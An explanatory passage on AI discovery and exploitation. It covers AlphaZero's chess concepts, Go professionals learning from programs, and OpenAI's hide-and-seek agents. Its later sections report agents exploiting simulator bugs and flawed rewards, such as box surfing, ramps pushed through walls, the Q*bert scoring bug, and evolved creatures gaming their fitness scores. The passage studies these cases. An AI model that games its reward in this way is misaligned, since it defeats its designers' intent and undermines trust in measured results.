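Chess programs had beaten the best human players for years before AlphaZero, so DeepMind tested it against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

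In several of these games AlphaZero gave up pawns or pieces without any quick way of winning them back. In return, its remaining pieces had more useful squares while the opponent's stood badly, often for the rest of the game. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, two English chess masters, analysed the games in their book *Game Changer* (2019) and also drew attention to AlphaZero's use of its rook's pawns, which start at the edges of the board. It often advanced one of them up to the enemy king's position, where the pawn took away escape squares and remained a danger well into the endgame.

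Human players had used both ideas before AlphaZero. Tigran Petrosian, who later became world champion, offered a rook for a bishop against Samuel Reshevsky in 1953 so that his knight could reach a good square. Attacking players had long pushed rook's pawns at a castled king, and the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for advancing them in quieter positions. Garry Kasparov was pleased to see that AlphaZero had a dynamic style much like his own. AlphaZero's play was surprising because it used these ideas so often and gave up material for so little immediate return.

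AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices worked against Stockfish 8 in the 2018 match, but that doesn't prove they were sound, since Stockfish might have misjudged the resulting positions. The match is still better evidence than a human game could provide, because Stockfish rarely missed a short tactical refutation.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues (2022) asked whether AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, had learned anything like a human understanding of chess. They looked for human concepts in the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A concept here is any feature of a position that a program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. The team took most of its concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 more.

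For each concept, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the concept from one layer's activations. They kept the formula simple so that a success would reflect information already laid out in the network and not computation done by the probe. They tested the probes on positions from human games that were left out of the probes' training, and repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the network's million-step training run. As controls, they trained probes on the bare description of the board and on random numbers.

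Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The researchers also estimated how much each piece counted in AlphaZero's evaluation of who was winning. The values settled close to the ones beginners learn, where a rook is worth about five pawns. So AlphaZero values the pieces much as people do on average, and it sacrifices them when other advantages in a particular position outweigh their value.

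The team checked the timing with Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors. Before he saw the other results, they gave him random samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He noticed that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the one at 32,000 evaluated it well. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he found that the main difference was king safety. Material and king safety gained weight in AlphaZero's evaluation in the same order.

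McGrath and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may contain something that usually accompanies king safety without using king safety itself. Some concepts, many of them involving pawns, never became predictable. The method can also find only ideas that somebody has already defined, so it would miss any new ones in the network.

The same study compared AlphaZero's openings with human history. Nearly all recorded games from 1400 to 1800 begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and other first moves became popular later. AlphaZero instead began with all 20 possible first moves equally likely and then narrowed them down. The researchers measured variety in bits of *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each move. An entropy of H is equivalent to an even choice among 2^H moves. By this measure, human players went from about 1.3 moves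 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero went from 20 to about 7 or 8. The exact levels aren't comparable, because the noise in training keeps some probability on every move, and the database has only 135 human games from before 1800.

AlphaZero did not always end up in the same place. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black's traditional reply is a small pawn move, which drives the bishop to a decision. Another reply, the Berlin defence, brings out the other knight. Players long considered it slightly worse, until Kramnik showed its value at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and recorded the final priors:

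| Training run | Berlin defence | Traditional pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

There is little difference between the two replies in chess theory, so neither pair of runs ended up with a bad move. But someone who had trained only the second version might have concluded that self-play vindicates the Berlin defence, and someone who had trained only the first might have concluded the opposite. A program's preference between two good moves may come from chance in a training run.

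In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a group of AlphaZero players with an added reward for playing differently from one another. The group solved twice as many difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including positions that a person can see are drawn but that chess programs misjudge. Choosing the best player for each opening added 50 rating points, equivalent to scoring about 57% against ordinary AlphaZero.

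Researchers have also tried to measure surprise. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used statistics from a chess engine's search to score how counter-intuitive a puzzle's solution is, then trained a puzzle generator with that score as part of its reward. The share of its puzzles that counted as counter-intuitive rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. However, how hard a move is for an engine to find only approximates how hard it is for a person. The move probabilities from AlphaGo's policy network, which was trained on human games, came closer to measuring human surprise.

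### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people have no name for, which McGrath's probes could not find. They started from AlphaZero's activations instead of a list of human concepts, and represented each candidate concept as a direction in the space of those activations.

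The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior alternative. They then calculated a direction, using as few of the activations as possible, along which positions in the preferred line scored higher than those in the inferior one. This produced many candidates, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. A concept had to be *teachable*, meaning another network could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. It also had to be *novel*, meaning it contained information missing from human chess games.

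The researchers tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles, counting women's and blitz titles. Each player first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated some of the concepts, then studied further puzzles along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new ones. The researchers didn't explain the ideas in words, since they had only the directions and the examples. All four did better after the learning phase.

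The researchers call the human study preliminary and small. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). If the three phases were equally long, each test had 12 to 16 puzzles, and one lucky answer would raise a player's score by 6 to 8 percentage points. Every player received the teaching, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just by getting used to this sort of puzzle. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing better against an opponent. The experiment makes it plausible that top players can pick up an unfamiliar idea from a few examples, but it doesn't show that they remembered the idea or won games with it.

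### How Go professionals changed

Go offers much more data, because nearly every professional has studied with a strong program since 2017. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program gave 50% after the human's move and 52% after its own, the human's move was two percentage points worse. The analysis generated 58 billion positions, or about 10,000 for each human move.

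Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also more often played novel moves, ones that had not appeared before in the recorded games, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish this alone, since many things changed in those years. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes two further studies that narrow down the cause. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly steady until a free program based on deep learning was released in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The other study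 found that Korean professionals serving in the army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service may also have left them less time to practise, but the contrast makes a general trend in Go an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

It is harder to tell how much the players understood. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves and play them without knowing why they work. Those moves would score highly on the researchers' measure, which uses a similar program to evaluate them, and could also count as novel the first time they appeared in a human game. Some of the measured creativity may therefore be copying from a source that isn't in the database. This would also explain how novelty and agreement with programs could rise together, since players were moving away from traditional human play and many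 of them were making similar changes.

Memorisation helps less later in a game, because play soon reaches a position that nobody has studied. To play well there, a professional needs a more general principle, such as AlphaGo's lower valuation of outside walls. For this reason, the four grandmasters who worked with AlphaZero's puzzles were tested on new positions. Nobody has run a comparable test on thousands of Go players.

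On 29 April 2026, an event in Seoul marked ten years since AlphaGo's match. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news agency Newspim, reports that Hassabis played a short exhibition game there against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest player. Hassabis, playing black, used the 3-3 invasion, which Kim describes as a typical AI technique. At move 18, Shin Jinseo played a move resembling AlphaGo's move 37. The game stopped after 29 moves when the ten-minute time limit ran out, so we can't tell from it whether either move was good in that position. Professionals would once have rejected both moves, but they had become familiar enough for a champion and an amateur to play them in a friendly game.

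Lee Sedol, speaking at another event at the same hotel that day, said that most of the room for human creativity in Go had disappeared, and warned people not to let AI take the lead in their thinking. The figures on novel moves don't settle whether he is right, because they end in 2021 and don't distinguish a player's own discoveries from borrowed ones. Shin Jinseo was more hopeful. He said that AI hasn't found the right answer to Go either, and that he intended to keep his own style while working with it.

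## How did hide-and-seek agents come to build forts and use ramps?

Go and chess existed long before anyone trained a program on them, but OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek was new. The researchers who studied the agents' strategies had also designed the arena, the objects in it and the rules, and these choices strongly affected which strategies appeared.

Baker and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. They built the arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. Each game also has a new random layout of walls and rooms, which the agents can't move.

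A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 (40%), the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, each team receives +1 or −1 depending only on whether the hiders are visible to the seekers, so hiders who stay out of sight to the end collect 144 points. An agent that leaves an 18-metre square receives −10.

The agents are simulated spheres that can push themselves across the floor and turn. They can also grab a nearby object in front of them or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view, but it also has 30 range sensors that measure the distance to things in every direction. The same neural network controls every agent on both teams, and its input includes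 which side the agent is on. When each agent had its own network, the agents still went through all six stages of strategy but needed more games.

### Six stages

Early in training, the agents moved clumsily. The seekers then learned to chase and the hiders to run away. Running was a poor defence because a hider in the open is visible from most of the arena. Hiders could therefore benefit from anything that blocked the seekers' view.

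After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them, and each hider often fetched its own box. Chasing was useless against a good fort because the seekers couldn't see through the boxes or unlock them, so they needed a way over the top.

After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. A fort now gave little protection if a ramp was within reach, so the hiders had to deal with the ramps as well as the walls.

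After only 10 million more games, the hiders began carrying the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building the fort. They probably learned this quickly because they could already move and lock boxes, and the same actions work on ramps. The seekers couldn't unlock the ramps and seemed to have no tools left.

Seekers began box surfing after about 380 million games, some 270 million after the hiders had learned to defend against ramps. Seekers could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, so any box the hiders left unlocked was now a danger to them.

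In the last stage, which Quanta Magazine places at 458 million games, the hiders locked all the boxes before they built their shelter. This used up much of their preparation time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because one or two hiders often can't lock everything in time, Baker and colleagues think.

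Reward is a poor guide to these stages because a team's score can rise when it improves or when its opponents get worse. The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both during and after the preparation phase. More ramp movement after that phase, for example, suggested that seekers had begun using ramps. The timings are approximate. The paper describes ramp defence as emerging at about 110 million games, but its separate measurement of the standard set-up gives 132.3 million.

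### What the designers expected

The first four stages, ending with ramp defence, are unsurprising given that the researchers had supplied boxes too high to climb unaided, ramps for climbing them, a way to lock objects and a preparation phase for building. The team had expected the game to end at ramp defence.

The environment was also adjusted before the published runs. According to the paper's contributions note, one researcher obtained the first results with tool use and then helped create the final environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, write that the first versions of the arena had no outer boundary, so hiders could win by running away forever behind a wall they carried. They write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a person might try, not exploits of the physics engine. OpenAI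 wrote in its blog post on the project that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

One variant of the game is a clearer example of a failed prediction, because the researchers state what they had designed it to produce. They wanted to see larger and more complex forts, so they scattered 50 pieces of food over a central square two-thirds as wide as the arena. Each piece that a seeker collected gave the seekers +3 and the hiders −3. Three hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 time steps to prepare while the two seekers couldn't move. For the last 60 of the game's 200 steps, the hiders couldn't move either, so whatever they had built had to protect the food without them. The researchers expected a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

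The hiders learned to trap the seekers instead of building a fort. After about 70 billion time steps of training, they looked for the immobile seekers during the preparation phase, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then quickly brought a box to close the trap, leaving the others room to get out. Baker and colleagues call the behaviour "completely surprising to us".

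Trapping the seekers earned more reward because it required less building. A fort around the food would have had to enclose nearly half the floor, while the trap used two walls of the arena's corner and needed only two boxes to complete it. The strategy relied on a rule that let hiders push seekers who couldn't resist, not on an error in the physics. The designers had missed the consequences of that rule.

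The hiders also learned this strategy under different rules. In the original version, hiders lost a point for being too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, the trap appeared in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trap took twice as long to appear, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with an elongated box.

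Another variant came closer to producing the forts the team wanted. Hiders earned extra reward for eating food while out of sight, and each piece they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort around all of it after 45 billion time steps. When it was a sixth as wide, they needed 15 billion, and when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The designers had correctly guessed what the agents might do, but whether the agents did it depended on a modest difference in the square's size.

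### What the progression depended on

The amount of experience used for each update strongly affected the agents' progress. In the standard set-up, each batch contained 64,000 chunks of play, each ten time steps long, or about 2,700 full games per batch. Agents trained this way reached ramp defence in 34 hours. Halving the batch size barely increased the number of games needed, but with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks the agents did not reach ramp defence within the number of games the team allowed. They might have done so with longer training.

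The paper doesn't explain this failure, but a plausible reason is that successes were rare. Suppose a seeker climbs into a fort by chance once in 1,000 games. A batch equivalent to 2,700 games would contain two or three such climbs, while a batch of 8,000 chunks, equivalent to about 330 games, would usually contain none. With the smaller batches, most updates would reflect chance differences between ordinary games and could undo what the agent had learned from an occasional success.

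The agents also needed help connecting their preparations to rewards that came much later. A hider may put a box in place at step 20 but can't earn anything before step 97. Training therefore uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the return still to come. If V(t) is its estimate at step t and r(t) the reward, the training method calculates

δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

credit for the action at step t = δ(t) + γλ · δ(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ(t+2) + …

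The quantity δ measures how much better or worse things went at one step than the critic predicted. The factor γ, set to 0.998, slightly discounts later rewards, and λ, set to 0.95, plays much the same role as in TD-Gammon. Their product is about 0.948, so a δ 13 steps after an action counts half as much as an immediate one, and a δ 77 steps after it counts less than 2% as much. The eventual reward therefore contributes almost nothing directly to the credit for moving a box at step 20. The hider gets credit mainly because the critic's estimate rises when the box closes a gap.

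Baker and colleagues gave the critic a view of the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents, which is possible because the critic is used only during training. When they limited the critic to what each agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use with the same amount of computing power. The limited critic couldn't detect a ramp just outside the fort, so presumably it couldn't estimate well enough whether moving a ramp had helped.

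Random variation between games mattered too. The team made the arena more uniform in steps, keeping the batch size the same:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls and rooms | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
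| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Removing the walls set the agents back the most, and no version without walls got as far as box surfing. In two of the versions that stopped at two stages, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Removing the walls hurt single hiders more than larger teams, perhaps because building a fort takes less work when a wall is already there.

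Variation probably helps because some random layouts make a difficult discovery easy. If a game starts with a ramp beside a wall and a seeker beside the ramp, a few lucky actions are enough to get the seeker over the wall. The seeker can learn from that success and gradually learn to use ramps farther away. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a method that deliberately favours such starting positions.

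Even small rule changes, such as changing the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own locks instead of letting teammates share them, could drastically increase the number of games the agents needed to learn. Competition drove the agents from one strategy to the next, but this progress depended on the details of the environment.

### Had the agents learned to use tools?

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with *intrinsic motivation*, a family of methods that reward an agent for exploring. In the version they used most, an agent receives a reward of 0.1/√N the Nth time it reaches a state. The reward is therefore 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth.

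The results depended on what counted as a state. When the researchers counted only the positions of boxes, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes to new places. When the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, the agent moved the boxes much less. The method divides each measurement into 30 ranges, so the two coordinates of a box's position have 900 possible combinations, while ten measurements have about 600 trillion. With that many combinations, nearly everything the agent does leads to a state it has never visited, so the reward gives it little reason to move a box in particular. A more advanced curiosity method, designed for many measurements at once, did only slightly better.

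The team concluded that curious agents need someone to pick out the interesting features of a complex world by hand, while competing agents don't. This is a fair description of the reward, but people also made many choices in designing the hide-and-seek arena. The comparison also measured meaningful interaction by how far agents and boxes moved, although an agent can push a box a long way for no purpose. The team judged from observation that the hide-and-seek agents behaved in a more humanlike way.

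The researchers ran five further tests to see whether agents could apply what they had learned to new tasks. They took networks trained on hide-and-seek or by curiosity, gave each a new final layer and trained it further on each task. They also trained new networks from scratch. For object counting, they kept the original network fixed and trained only an added part that gave the answer.

| Test | Task | How hide-and-seek training compared |
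|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes will lock, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
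| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter construction task most resembles fort building, but agents that had built forts in millions of games learned it no faster than a new network did. The team also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. On the two building tasks, a network from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Memory improved more clearly, with the network from the final stage scoring 20% better on the lock and return task than the one from the first.

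Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what the networks had learned for further training to separate them. They think the networks did better on three tasks because they could reuse their representations of the arena, while the other two tasks would have required reusing skills. The tests may also have put these networks at a slight disadvantage. Each task had a single agent, so the inputs that described other players were filled with zeros, which never happened in hide-and-seek.

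The agents coped with modest changes to the game itself. With four to six hiders, or three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, although training had never included so many. So they had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions, but less than a general understanding that boxes can enclose things and ramps lead over walls. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that the question is whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to reproduce the ability of people and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer tests suggest that hide-and-seek mostly fitted agents to one niche.

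### Later versions of the game

Recent agents can start with general knowledge of tools. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, put a pretrained foundation model into a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the arena, and then the seeker takes over. Each sees only images from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the agents review their attempts and write lessons for the next round in files called playbooks.

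Hiders built shelters within 20 games (by the fourth round), and seekers used ramps within 50 (by the tenth). In one game, a seeker's jump from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. *AgentGarten* reports these figures alongside the original experiment's 25 million and 100 million games but warns against treating them as a direct comparison of efficiency. The original agents started with random networks, whereas the new ones already knew about objects and tools from their training on web data, which may well have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment. The new agents mainly had to put a familiar idea into practice, so their success provides little evidence about whether competition alone can produce the idea.

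Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, came much closer to repeating the original. They used the same arena, network design and training settings with new software, and their agents went through chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's. In an arena twice the size, reaching ramp defence took nearly twice as long with the same computing power. The replication makes it unlikely that the first four stages depended on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training software, though it isn't fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both projects.

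*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is a much looser test, despite its title. Its seekers are drones that can fly in through windows, and its hiders learned to block openings by training on a series of levels that the researchers designed.

The original paper shows three training runs of its main experiment. Even if all three went through all six stages, three runs can't establish that the progression is reliable. A stage with a 60% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all three about 22% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, seeing a stage in three out of three runs rules out only chances below about 37% per run.

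In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) ran at least eight training runs for each set-up they tested. Ingmar Kanitscheider was one of the original hide-and-seek researchers. The pair used a simpler arena from the first project, with one room in a corner, two boxes and a ramp, but enlarged it from 6 to 9 metres across. The agents soon learned to chase and to block the doors in every set-up, but with random starting positions, seekers learned to use the ramp in only 60% of runs, and hiders learned to take it away from them in only 25%.

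The researchers then added a *teacher*, another learning agent that chose where the boxes and ramp started. In one version, they trained two critics from different random starting points and rewarded the teacher for layouts on which the critics disagreed, because disagreement suggests there is still something to learn. Every run then reached ramp use, and 89% reached ramp defence. When they instead rewarded the teacher for layouts on which a single critic's predictions were wrong, every run reached both stages. So without a teacher, a run could fail to find a strategy that the same agents could learn, because the right accident hadn't happened often enough.

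These percentages don't apply to the original game, because the larger arena made accidental discoveries rarer. But they show that whether a strategy appears can depend on the random starting point of a run, as AlphaZero's preference between two chess openings did. A team that had trained only once in the larger arena might have reported that hide-and-seek leads only to forts.

None of these later studies reports box surfing. Mei and colleagues describe the progression only as far as ramp defence. In Kanitscheider and Edwards's arena, successful hiders dragged the ramp into their room, so the seekers had no ramp for climbing onto a box. Repeated experiments therefore give decent support for forts and ramp use, but the evidence for box surfing, the strategy that most surprised the designers, comes only from the original project.

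More runs would now take much less computing time. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment so that a single graphics processor simulates more than 1.9 million time steps a second. At that speed, the 458 million games that led to the final stage would take about 16 hours to simulate, not counting the time needed to run and train the networks. A few dozen runs of that length would show whether agents usually or only rarely learn box surfing.

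## Which flaws in simulated worlds have agents exploited?

Box surfing depended on a shortcut in how OpenAI's agents move. The agents have no legs or wheels, so the designers gave them a movement action that applies a horizontal force directly to the body, even off the ground. Baker and colleagues explain that a separate grab action binds the agent to a nearby object for as long as it stays switched on. A seeker on top of a box can therefore grab the box and move at the same time, taking the box with it.

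A person couldn't glide across a room like this. Someone who walks pushes backwards on the floor, and the floor pushes them forwards with equal force. On top of a box they would push backwards on the box instead, and if they are also holding on to it, the two forces cancel. Let m be the mass of the rider and M the mass of the box. The acceleration a that they share depends only on forces from outside the pair:

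(m + M) · a = sum of outside forces

When a real person rides a box, the only outside horizontal force on the person and box together is friction from the floor. People can jerk a chair along while sitting in it by shifting their weight suddenly, because friction holds the chair against gentle movements but not violent ones, but they can't ride it smoothly. In the simulator, the agent's push produces no opposite reaction on the box, so it acts as an outside force, and the box slides as soon as the push exceeds the friction underneath.

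The missing counterforce makes no difference while the agent stands on the floor, because the floor wouldn't have moved anyway. It matters only when the agent stands on something that can slide. The mistake was in the force itself, so surfing was possible even if the physics engine calculated the force's effects correctly. One fix would be to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. An agent could then still climb a locked ramp, but an agent holding the loose box it stands on would not move.

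Surfing also raised the seekers high enough to look over walls as they moved, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Runaway hiders and vanishing ramps

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other exploits the agents found besides box surfing. In rare cases, hiders ran endlessly behind an object they carried. Hiders also removed ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulation handled contact between objects. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, they did this by shoving the ramps through walls at a certain angle. Seekers exploited ramps too. Tech Monitor quotes OpenAI's announcement that a seeker who runs at a wall with a ramp at the right angle can launch itself upward.

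These reports are anecdotes, so they show that the flaws existed but say little about how often agents used them.

The team dealt with the runaways by adding the penalty of −10 for leaving the play area. Whether a penalty of this size works depends on how often it applies. Each step a hider spends hidden instead of seen raises its reward by 2, from −1 to +1. If the penalty applied only once per game, six extra hidden steps would more than make up for it. If it applies at every step outside, running away never helps, because a hidden step there earns −9, less than the −1 for being seen inside the play area.

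A penalty like this discourages the exploit but doesn't make it impossible. It also applies only to the behaviour it specifies. A penalty for leaving the arena doesn't stop agents from pushing a ramp out, and in a simpler version of the arena the team also penalised agents for bringing objects outside. Neither rule corrects the contact physics that let a ramp pass through a wall. Above all, designers can't penalise behaviour they haven't thought of, which is why the published game had no rule against surfing.

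### Why simulators have errors to exploit

A simulator can't follow motion continuously. It calculates where everything is, jumps ahead by a small time step and calculates again. The simplest way to do this, called the Euler method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during the step. For a body part swinging back and forth as if on a spring, this assumption adds energy at every step:

energy after the step = energy before · (1 + (2πfΔt)²)

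Here f is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of each step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which an observer might never notice. The energy of a part that swings ten times a second grows about 51-fold each second.

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into this problem in 1994 when he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. According to Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, his first simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

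Contact between objects causes a different kind of error. An object moving at 5 metres a second covers 5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so it can be above the floor at one step and partly inside it at the next. The simulator then pushes it back out, which can give it more energy than it had before the collision. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the correction threw them upwards, and the robots vibrated across the floor. Similar errors probably also explain the ramps that went through walls and the seekers that flew off ramps.

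Simulator designers accept small errors to gain speed, and a person testing the program may never meet the rare situations in which those errors grow large. Training covers far more situations. The 458 million games of hide-and-seek played before the final stage amount to about 110 billion time steps, so an accident that happens once in a million steps would occur about 110,000 times. A human tester making ten moves a second for eight hours a day would wait three or four days to see it once, and might then dismiss it as a glitch. Training reinforces it if it increases the agent's reward.

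Exploits can also be easier to learn than the intended behaviour. In an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, described in the same collection, small wheeled robots evolved to drive towards a light. The designers intended them to steer smoothly, but many spun their way there. Far more controller settings produced useful spinning than smooth steering, so random changes were much more likely to lead to spinning. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and it coped better with differences between individual robots. But a flaw that rewards almost any fast twitch is easier to find than a coordinated swimming stroke for the same reason.

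### Errors in physics and programs

Sims, Cheney, and Watson and Ficici all used evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to many candidate designs or programs, score each one with a *fitness function*, and breed the next generation from those with the highest scores. Unlike the policy-gradient update, these algorithms don't need to assign credit to individual actions. But as in reinforcement learning, the score alone determines what survives.

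Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. In the video game NERO, evolving robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game's engine. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier when he got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously early. The programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot and gave a perfect score.

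After Sims repaired his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In other cases, repairing one error only uncovered another. William Punch and a group of physicists used simulated evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested formula for the forces between them. The best result put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the formula to forbid this. The next result broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

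Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes show that such exploits occur in many kinds of simulation, but because they were selected this way, they can't show what proportion of experiments are affected.

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network to play it using a simple evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, and let each copy play one game. They then moved the original network's parameters towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

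In one training run, the network completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. For reasons nobody has explained, the game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started blinking and the network gained nearly a million points before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous best score was about 24,000, and that even after decades of play, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

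The trained network couldn't trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts, which brought its average down to about 263,000. The other two training runs averaged roughly 16,700 and 5,100, which suggests they never found the bug.

The same algorithm found another trick in Q\*bert, which the two papers explain differently. The agent jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one, and it repeated the cycle indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In the first account, the program worked as written and its rules for points and lives allowed an endless loop, whereas in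 the second the program was faulty. Both look the same on screen, so a researcher may not be able to tell from a recording alone what needs repair.

### Rewards that ask for the wrong thing

An agent can also exploit its reward in a world whose physics is sound. When Sims first evolved creatures to walk, he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over, some of them somersaulting to travel farther. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

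Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

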